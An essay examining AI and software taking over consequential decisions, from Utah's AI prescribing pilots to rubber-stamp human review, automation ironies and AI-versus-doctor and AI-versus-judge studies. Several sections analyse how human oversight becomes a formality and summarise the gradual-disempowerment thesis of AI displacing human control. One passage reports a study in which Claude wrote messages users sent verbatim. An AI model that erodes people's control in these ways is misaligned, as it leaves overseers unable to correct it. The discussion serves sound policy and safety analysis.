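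### Where software already decides

Lenders handed over decisions first. The company now called FICO sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958, and in 1995 the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced software that assesses whole mortgage applications. *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compared Freddie Mac's software with human underwriters and found that the software predicted default more accurately and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had underserved. Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in that result. Still, it illustrates the harm human decisions can do, since underwriters would have refused some families who could repay.

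In medicine, the longest-running example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs taken in an ordinary clinic and gives a result without a clinician interpreting them. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to return in 12 months. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people in primary care. The system caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

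That trial did not show that the software outperforms eye specialists, but many patients never see one, which is a stronger argument for using it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI examination at a regular appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. The software's decision was the best available for the other 78%, because nobody else was going to make one.

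#### Doctronic's renewals

Utah also justifies its prescribing pilots partly as a way to improve access. Under the first, which began in January 2026, patients can pay the company Doctronic $4 to renew one of about 190 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It bars the AI from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances. Doctors must approve the first 250 requests in each class of medicine, then review the next 1,000 after the AI has handled them. After that, the AI has full autonomy.

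Progress has been slower than that design suggests. After about three months, every request still needed a clinician's approval, and *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing all of them. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) relays figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made from January to September, or about a quarter.

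The safety results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the AI had acted alone, it would have renewed about 6% of all requests (0.72 × 0.09) against a physician's judgment. Doctronic has also publicly claimed no adverse events and 97% agreement, though the 97% may be based on different decisions. The company's own physicians reviewed the recommendations in those five months, and Utah has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the data.

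Nonalgorithmic adds that both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 renewals. That is at least one in every 180 requests, and the rate is higher if the physicians reviewed only some requests. In analyses it gave the state, Doctronic had rated the risk in earlier disagreements as minor to moderate at most, but those analyses covered only the first months.

#### Nolla's acne treatments

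Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further, because the AI writes a patient's first prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's own account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 100 | two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
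| 2 | up to 500 | a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | everyone after that | a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | none given |

Bruce described the last stage as a review of a weekly sample, but in this account weekly review happens in stage 2, when physicians still check every case. Before moving to the next stage, Nolla must show at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

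The app treats only adults with mild to moderate acne. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser Zaid Fadul says the app may prescribe only topical drugs and passes anything else to his clinicians. Patients answer weekly check-in questions, and those who do not improve also go to a clinician. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) adds that severe or complex cases go to a doctor from the start.

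Removing approval in stages lets the state watch the AI make real decisions while a physician can still stop them. But agreement with physicians is a strange test for software that is supposed to outperform them. An AI that disagreed with doctors on 8% of patients would fail even if it was right every time, while one that copied their mistakes would pass. The test can show that the software is about as good as a doctor, which may be enough when the alternative is a three-month wait for a dermatologist. To show that it is better, Utah would have to compare patients' skin some weeks later.

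### What made these decisions suitable

All four systems choose from a short list of options. IDx-DR has two possible results, and Doctronic's AI can either renew a prescription or pass the request on. A short list is easier to test and limits the harm from mistakes. The acne app, for example, cannot prescribe a dangerous pill even if it badly misreads a face.

Feedback varies more in speed and completeness. Acne patients report back within a week. A lender may wait months to see a borrower default, and it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. A missed case of retinopathy may stay hidden until the next annual screening. Lenders could automate despite the delay because they had records of millions of old loans, whereas a new prescribing service has to collect most of its evidence while it operates.

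Most of the errors can also be reversed to some degree. A patient can stop using a cream, and a rejected applicant can try another bank. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for a later examination to help, though lost sight may not come back. This argument is weaker for Doctronic's list, which includes corticosteroids, antidepressants and drugs that prevent blood clots, as Aaron and Robertson (2026) point out in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*. A patient who should have stopped an anticlotting drug can bleed to death within the prescription's 90 days, and a patient who wrongly goes without it can have a stroke.

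Companies have reasons to move beyond the cases that suit them. Fadul hopes to treat patients as young as 13 and sees promise in urinary infections and radiology. In April 2026, Utah approved another pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric medication. Its limits are tighter than Doctronic's, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, and patients must be stable and already under a psychiatrist's treatment plan. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warns that one approved use of AI tends to lead quickly to a much larger one. Good results with a low-risk drug such as acne cream are little evidence of how well AI would handle a teenager's antidepressants.

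### Failures too rare for a pilot to find

A small pilot can miss a serious danger. If none of n patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For Nolla's 500 patients that is 0.6%, or 600 people if 100,000 eventually use the app. Nobody expects acne cream to harm that many people, but the evidence for this comes from decades of experience with the drugs and hardly at all from the pilot. Nolla also tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, which helps catch errors on unusual faces but not problems caused by how real patients behave.

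In the spring, members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned about from the news. The Utah Medical Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires reassessment, and that patients who go without it may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician.

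That safeguard works only if the AI can recognize a complex case. According to Nonalgorithmic's description of their article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues found no public sign that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Some of the drugs, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use.

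Supporters can answer that busy doctors also renew prescriptions without looking at much. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed whether to require access to patients' health records, and compared the AI with how clinicians routinely make these decisions. This is the right comparison, since a rare failure counts against the software only if doctors fail less often. But it is a better argument for giving the AI blood test results than for letting it decide without them. If software cannot get a fact that regularly changes the decision, there is not yet much reason to trust the claim that it decides better.

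### One error in many patients at once

A program can repeat the same mistake across many patients, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. If doctors harmed 1% of 100,000 patients each year, independently of one another, the total would be close to 1,000 every year. Software that normally harmed 0.5% of those patients, but had a 0.5% chance each year of a faulty update that harmed everyone, would also harm about 1,000 a year on average. It would harm about 500 in most years and all 100,000 in a year with a faulty update.

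A society might reasonably prefer the doctors, because hospitals could not cope with 100,000 injured patients at once. The best decision for each patient may therefore not be the best policy for all of them, and comparing only average error rates does not show this.

But a repeated error is also easier to find and correct. Under Nolla's 10% sample, a single bad prescription has a 10% chance of review. If the same fault affects 22 prescriptions, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The company can then fix the fault for everyone in a day, whereas a doctor with a bad habit may keep it until she retires. Doctors also share errors when a generation learns from the same mistaken guideline.

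That reply holds only if the reviewer recognises the fault and the fault does its harm slowly. Monthly sampling would be far too slow to catch a bad update to software that doses insulin. A company could release each update to a few hundred patients first and keep the old version ready to restore. Neither precaution requires a person to approve each dose.

### Who pays

When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient knows whom to sue and which board to complain to. Jaiswal and colleagues found that with Doctronic, responsibility is spread across the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. Utah also exempted the company from the usual duty to keep patients' medical records and provide them to patients, which could make a mistake harder to prove.

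Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies. Mello says courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because no one has brought them a case. In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, Tyroch (2026) asked the AMA to draft model laws against AI prescribing, although the AMA's policy is already that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its errors.

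Utah's later contract with Nolla comes closer to that. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's outputs, and it must review those terms before launch. So a state can largely settle who pays for harm without returning each prescription decision to a doctor. Liability also gives the company a reason to find its own errors. Mortgage lenders have always had such a reason, because they lose money when their software approves a loan that fails.

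## The case that the human decision is often a formality

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused to pay more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The news outlet ProPublica found these figures in internal company records. An algorithm had picked out the claims, and the doctors could reject them in batches without opening a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson describes a system for speeding up payment for routine, low-cost screenings.

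Each doctor had formal authority over those claims, because she could approve any of them. But she must have had almost no real authority, because nobody can learn much about a patient in 1.2 seconds. Some researchers see this as an extreme case of a common pattern, in which who signs a decision matters less than who shaped it before it reached the signer. If they are right, a hospital that stopped requiring doctors' signatures would end up with much the same decisions.

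### How control moves while the signature stays

Choosing which cases officials see already gives a good deal of control. The UK's Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called IPIC to search its records and recommend what officials should consider doing next about a person, including deportation. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that results are listed in order of priority, and that staff can accept or reject each one and have no targets for either. Officials therefore decide the cases they see, but they have less control over who comes up for a decision in a given week. A count of overrides will not include anyone the tool never puts forward.

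Disagreeing with the tool also takes more work than agreeing. Privacy International, a campaign group, found that officials have to explain their decision when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. An official with many cases to decide can save time by accepting, even if nobody has told her to.

Cigna's system had a similar imbalance. A doctor could refuse a whole batch of claims at once, but had to open a claim's file to find a reason to approve it. Even when Cigna's doctors reviewed cases individually, they had little time. According to a ProPublica article on the website of PNHP, an American physicians' organisation, dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. One doctor recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the job well that quickly.

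Software can also change what a person thinks about. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider. A judge might reject the software's recommendation and still decide differently than she would have without seeing it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about doctors, caseworkers and recruiters, who may remain responsible for a decision after a system has redirected their attention.

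Training does not reliably prevent this. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians in the trial first took a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They then worked through six written cases with AI suggestions available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the suggestions. In one case, a woman's blood test pointed to the muscle disease myasthenia gravis, but the AI suggested ALS and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. Since everyone took the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped, but the AI clearly still had considerable influence after the course.

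In several of these examples, people gave the software control. Managers at Cigna set the time limits, and someone at the Home Office decided which answers would need an explanation. Real authority may therefore move from the doctor or official to whoever configures the system, whose name is unlikely to appear on any decision.

### Monitoring a machine that does the job better

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a related problem in factories and power stations where a computer controls the process and a human operator watches for trouble. The operator used to run the process by hand, but skills fade without practice, so after some years of watching he may be a beginner again. He takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

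Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators of more reliable systems get less practice, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on skills the staff had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would never acquire. Researchers have since begun to measure whether something similar is happening to doctors who use AI.

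A radiologist is in a better position than a plant operator in some ways, because she examines each scan and can usually take another ten minutes safely. But one of Bainbridge's ironies still applies to her. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asked the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Bainbridge's point is a little too strong. A doctor who knows that her patient has stopped taking his tablets can correct an AI that lacks this fact, even if the AI has better judgment. But the point is hard to rebut when the doctor and the AI are looking at the same scan.

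### What a human check makes acceptable

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise the discretion of the person using the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term precisely.

Green argues that none of these approaches is likely to work. An agency can satisfy the first by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. People with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London, for example, believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Requiring officials to understand the algorithm may not help either, because in some experiments explanations made people trust an algorithm's wrong answers more.

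Some of this evidence does not fit well with the idea that the human decision is a formality. Green also reports that American judges regularly override recommendations to release defendants, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These judges clearly have real authority. Their overrides may be a good argument against relying on human oversight, but the problem is the opposite of the one at Cigna.

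Green's second criticism is that a human check makes people accept software they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness but let judges consider its scores if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

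The court's position is somewhat more coherent than that, since a score could change the outcome of a few close cases without deciding most cases. But judges would need a score they could trust in those close cases, and telling them to use discretion does not make the score more accurate. *Humanwashing* (2026) extends the complaint to companies and researchers who offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance but rarely explain what that person will be able to do.

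### Who gets the blame

The person who signs also tends to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and just over four minutes later the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes. But the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in planes that mainly needed monitoring, as Bainbridge had feared. Airbus also knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on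 this plane. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly as long as it gave the pilots a specified time to take over.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and lawsuits focused on the computer or its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technician had no way to know the machine had malfunctioned, and that investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when they seem to have had a chance to step in. A doctor with the right to override an AI will seem to have had that chance, even if she lacked the time or information to use it.

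Experiments with mock jurors suggest that disagreeing with AI could expose doctors to legal risk. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes research that gave more than 1,300 people imaginary malpractice cases. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% did so for a missed lung cancer. Both percentages were higher than when the AI had also missed the problem, although fewer jurors blamed the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

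These jurors may have been reasonable, since the radiologist had received a correct warning and rejected it. The results are therefore weak evidence that people blame doctors unfairly, but better evidence that disagreeing with AI is risky. A radiologist who knows about these results has a reason to order another test whenever the AI flags something, even when she is fairly sure the AI is wrong.

### From single decisions to whole institutions

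*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to economies, cultures and states. It argues that people influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need people to function. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, for example, and an official or police officer can refuse an order. If AI does this work, people lose their implicit influence. Their explicit influence may weaken too, because a government that no longer depends on its citizens has less reason to listen to them.

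This can happen without any AI seeking power. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and countries put similar pressure on one another. In a mild version, politicians still pass laws but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the worst version, people can no longer get what they need to survive.

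Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight as one remedy but expect it to be mostly a stopgap. The more an oversight rule reduces speed or accuracy, the more a company gains by evading it, and an easy way to evade it is to have someone sign off on the AI's decisions without reading them.

This is a forecast, and much of it is hard to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Recent years give little reason to doubt that assumption, but it is much less certain that voters, courts and companies would keep giving up control after seeing the results.

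Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000. In some of these, the AI wrote an entire personal message that the user appeared to send word for word. The potential for disempowerment became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations where it was greater. These findings are about individuals and don't test the claims about states, but they suggest that people may not object while handing decisions over.

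### When a rarely used veto still works

A veto can affect decisions even when people rarely use it. If a vendor expects doctors to reject bad recommendations, and the hospital to cancel its contract after enough rejections, it has a reason to fix the software first. Suppose the vendor saves $1 for every fault it leaves in, and doctors look closely at 2% of cases and recognise half of the faults there. They then catch one fault in 100, so the vendor loses money by leaving faults in if each caught fault costs it more than $100. Doctors can have this effect while checking very few cases, but if they never recognise a fault, no penalty will be large enough.

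*Gradual Disempowerment* relies on the same mechanism. Soldiers seldom refuse orders, but the possibility that they will makes governments behave better. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly distinguishes overseers, who can intervene without taking part in every decision, from people who must approve every decision but may only rubber-stamp it. An auditor who read 100 Cigna files properly might have had more control over the algorithm than a doctor who signed 60,000 refusals in a month.

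A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that human review is a formality either, because reviewers should usually agree with a good AI. Suppose that lending software gets 2% of applications wrong. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time, while a reviewer who never opened a file would agree every time. Over 50 applications, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the software makes no mistakes and the two reviewers leave identical records. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accordingly treats trust in a system that works well as part of good oversight.

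Some official guidance nevertheless treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. A manager could satisfy that guidance by telling staff to disagree more often, which would probably add errors. An agency would do better to follow Green's advice and improve or stop using software that needs a lot of overrides.

### Whether better design can restore control

If a system's design can take authority away from people, changing the design might restore some of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to do this. People can record their own judgment before they see the AI's, explain why they agree or disagree with it, and have enough time to do both. Someone else can then audit a sample of the cases where they agreed with the AI. The Home Office could require explanations for agreement as well as disagreement by changing a form.

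Green accepts that asking for a preliminary decision can help, and he considers it an open question whether better design would. The main obstacle to preliminary decisions is the time they take. A radiologist who reads every scan before she sees the AI's finding saves no time, and saving time may be why the hospital bought the software. Writing down reasons can also become as mechanical as copying down readings was for Bainbridge's operators.

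A visible safeguard may protect the doctor more than the patient. In a follow-up to the mock-juror research, nearly 75% of jurors found that a radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, but only 53% did when she read it twice. She reached the same wrong conclusion both times, so the second reading reduced her blame without helping the patient. A hospital could introduce double reading to limit its legal risk without checking whether it changed any diagnoses.

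### Evidence instead of a signature

Before a government agency uses an algorithm under human oversight, Green would require it to show in experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff concerned, that people can oversee the algorithm and that their decisions improve. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, Green is willing to let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he wants people to decide without it.

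Kulveit and colleagues want evidence about whole institutions, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Signatures would not reveal this share, because executives could sign all of those decisions however little they contributed.

A hospital that says its radiologists make the decisions would likewise need to know what they would have concluded without the AI. It could have them record their own reading of a random sample of scans before the AI's finding appears. If the final reports followed the AI almost every time it disagreed with the radiologist's first reading, the AI would have the real authority over those scans. The hospital could then no longer honestly tell patients that a doctor had made the decision, even though the arrangement might well be the best one for them.

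## How far AI outperforms experts at real decisions

A high test score does not show that AI makes better decisions in a hospital, court or bank. Researchers usually compare AI with experts on cases with known answers so that they can score both. Doctors and lenders must decide without knowing the answer, and a judge may never learn it. The size of AI's lead depends on what researchers asked each side to decide, what they let each side look up, and how they determined who was right.

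### Diagnosing difficult cases

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, found the right diagnosis in 83% of difficult cases. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. These results come from a paper published in *Science* in October 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

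In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the research, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations, so no patients took part. Each begins with a few sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers, but reveals only what the doctor or AI has asked for. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the model invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was a dead end. Another model marks the final diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same care as the published diagnosis.

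MAI-DxO has a language model play five doctors who debate each case. One ranks the likely diagnoses, for example, and another argues against the top-ranked one. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the five roles, the underlying model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

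In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO scored up to 85.5% and the 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other online source, so that they couldn't find the published answers. Doctors normally look things up, so the rule also made them perform worse than they would at work. This explains only part of the gap. In the later figures, references raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points, but MAI-DxO still led by 47 points.

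All 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. Microsoft has not published a comparison with a team, so the results show only that MAI-DxO outperforms generalists working alone.

The journal's cases also leave out healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system could therefore excel on these cases and still do harm in an ordinary clinic. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and that a system detects it in 83% of those who have it but wrongly suspects it in 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, it would find about 8 of the 10 who are ill and send about 500 others for tests they don't need.

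The *Science* paper partly addresses this with a set of more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Those were also simulations. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently.

### Second opinions on real emergency patients

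That hospital had already supplied records for a smaller study of real patients. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 79 randomly selected emergency cases. Adam Rodman, who later made the accountability argument with Parsons, was one of the senior researchers. The model and the physicians gave second opinions at three stages, based on the record at that point. Two other physicians graded the answers and could rarely tell which came from the AI. The table shows how often the model and each of the two physicians named the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

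| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the emergency room | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model led the better physician by nine patients on arrival and by three at admission. Its lead was largest when doctors knew least, which is when a quick and correct guess is most useful. The version published in *Science* in 2026 has 76 cases and similar results. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) gives arrival scores of 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

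Two doctors are too few to represent all emergency physicians, so "superhuman" is a strong word for this result. The design also left out some of what doctors do well, such as examining patients. The two physicians who gave second opinions, like o1, had to work from the notes of nurses and doctors who had already examined the patients. However, o1 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

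Emergency doctors also don't always need an exact diagnosis to decide who needs treatment immediately, who can go home and which dangerous conditions to rule out. On a separate set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues checked what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list. An early version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the physicians. A score for diagnosis alone also doesn't measure whether a model recommends unnecessary tests. Brodeur warns, in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model can name the right diagnosis and still suggest "unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm".

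### Choosing a treatment

Parsons and Rodman defended the doctor's role in treatment, and in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026), Parsons adds that doctors are still better than AI at weighing the options. The available tests do not clearly support him. Brodeur and colleagues gave the early version of o1 five written cases, based on real patients, and asked what to do next. It scored a median of 86%. In an earlier study of the same cases, physicians scored 34% with ordinary references and 41% with an older AI model. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases and found that they were worst at listing the possible diagnoses and better at both making the final diagnosis and managing the patient.

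But a panel of 25 physicians had helped develop and score the five cases that Brodeur and colleagues used, so a high score means that the model recommended what expert doctors considered right. For a patient with a severe infection, their judgment may be as close to a correct answer as anyone can get. It is a poor standard for the 84-year-old with the pancreatic tumour, because experts could agree on surgery that he does not want. A written case also includes the facts its writers consider relevant, whereas a doctor has to discover them.

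*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer et al., 2025) found a smaller lead for AI in real treatment decisions. The study examined 461 online urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. Software from K Health interviewed each patient and recommended a diagnosis and treatment, and a physician then made the decision. Expert reviewers rated 77% of the software's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians' decisions.

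The patients mostly had common complaints, such as coughs and urinary infections, and the study included only visits where the software was confident enough to make a recommendation. K Health also funded the study. The physicians could have looked at the software's advice, so the study doesn't cleanly compare AI with unaided doctors. The results suggest that AI's advantage can extend to routine treatment. But the reviewers rated the decisions without tracking which patients recovered faster, so the study again judged quality by agreement with experts.

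### AI as a judge

Researchers can write a legal case so that the rules give one answer, then see who reaches it. Legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann did this with 61 US federal judges. In their invented case, a car accident badly injured a passenger, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her collect all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

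Some judges received a version set in a Wyoming court, which must use the law of the state where the accident happened. Others received one set in South Dakota, whose courts use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger seemed more deserving, which should have made no difference.

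Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same materials 200 times. It chose the legally correct state every time, compared with 52% of the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Running one model 200 times is more like asking one judge 200 times than asking 200 judges, but it does show that the result was not luck.

The judges probably did better than their score suggests. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota law required the answer counted as correct, because it lets a court weigh several connections to each state. Wyoming's rule gives courts much less discretion. If the four versions of the case in each state count equally, the judges followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming and 45% in South Dakota. They also had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Even so, they got Wyoming's clear rule wrong in nearly a quarter of cases,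 which puts them well behind GPT-5.

#### Whether following the law is better judging

Some of the judges may have known what the law required and disliked the result. The law required them to apply the cap in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in 31%. They were further from the correct share in South Dakota, where the vaguer law made the cap easier to avoid. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice to a badly injured woman. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional, so the judges' apparent discomfort had some legal basis.

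GPT-5 was better at applying the law as written, but it may have been the worse judge if judges should also prevent unjust results, as legal realists argue. Posner and Saran suggest that AI's strict rule-following could endanger the rule of law, because human judges' departures from the rules may help the law develop and remain accepted by the public.

That argument is strongest for a judge who openly explains why a rule is unjust, since a higher court can then agree or disagree. Most of the judges' opinions did not mention the effect of the cap. A defendant who loses $500,000 because a judge quietly chose the more generous state's law cannot challenge the real reason on appeal.

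*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), an earlier experiment, found a less flattering reason why judges depart from the law, which is sympathy for the defendant. It gave GPT-4o an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. Spamann and another colleague had already given the case to 31 federal judges, varying whether an earlier decision supported the conviction and whether the commander had shown remorse. When the earlier decision supported the conviction and the commander had shown remorse, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Law students decided much as GPT-4o did.

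The judges did not have to follow the earlier decision, and remorse might conceivably bear on what the commander had intended. But freeing only the more likeable of two commanders who did the same thing is hard to defend as justice. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too. The model mentioned the commander's later work for reconciliation but still found it irrelevant.

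A model can also be consistently wrong. In the car accident cases, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the driver and passenger lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. It therefore followed the law in 50% of the cases, a result that could be mistaken for guessing.

### Defendants whose behaviour nobody sees

Researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases him. They call such gaps in outcome data the selective labels problem, and it makes it difficult to compare algorithms with judges fairly. If an algorithm would release 100 people whom judges jailed, nobody knows how many of them would have fled. Assuming that they would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released is risky, because the judges may have noticed something missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

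In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly solved this problem using more than 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Some judges released many more defendants than others, although the court calendar gave them similar mixes of cases. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known, and ask which of them an algorithm would have jailed.

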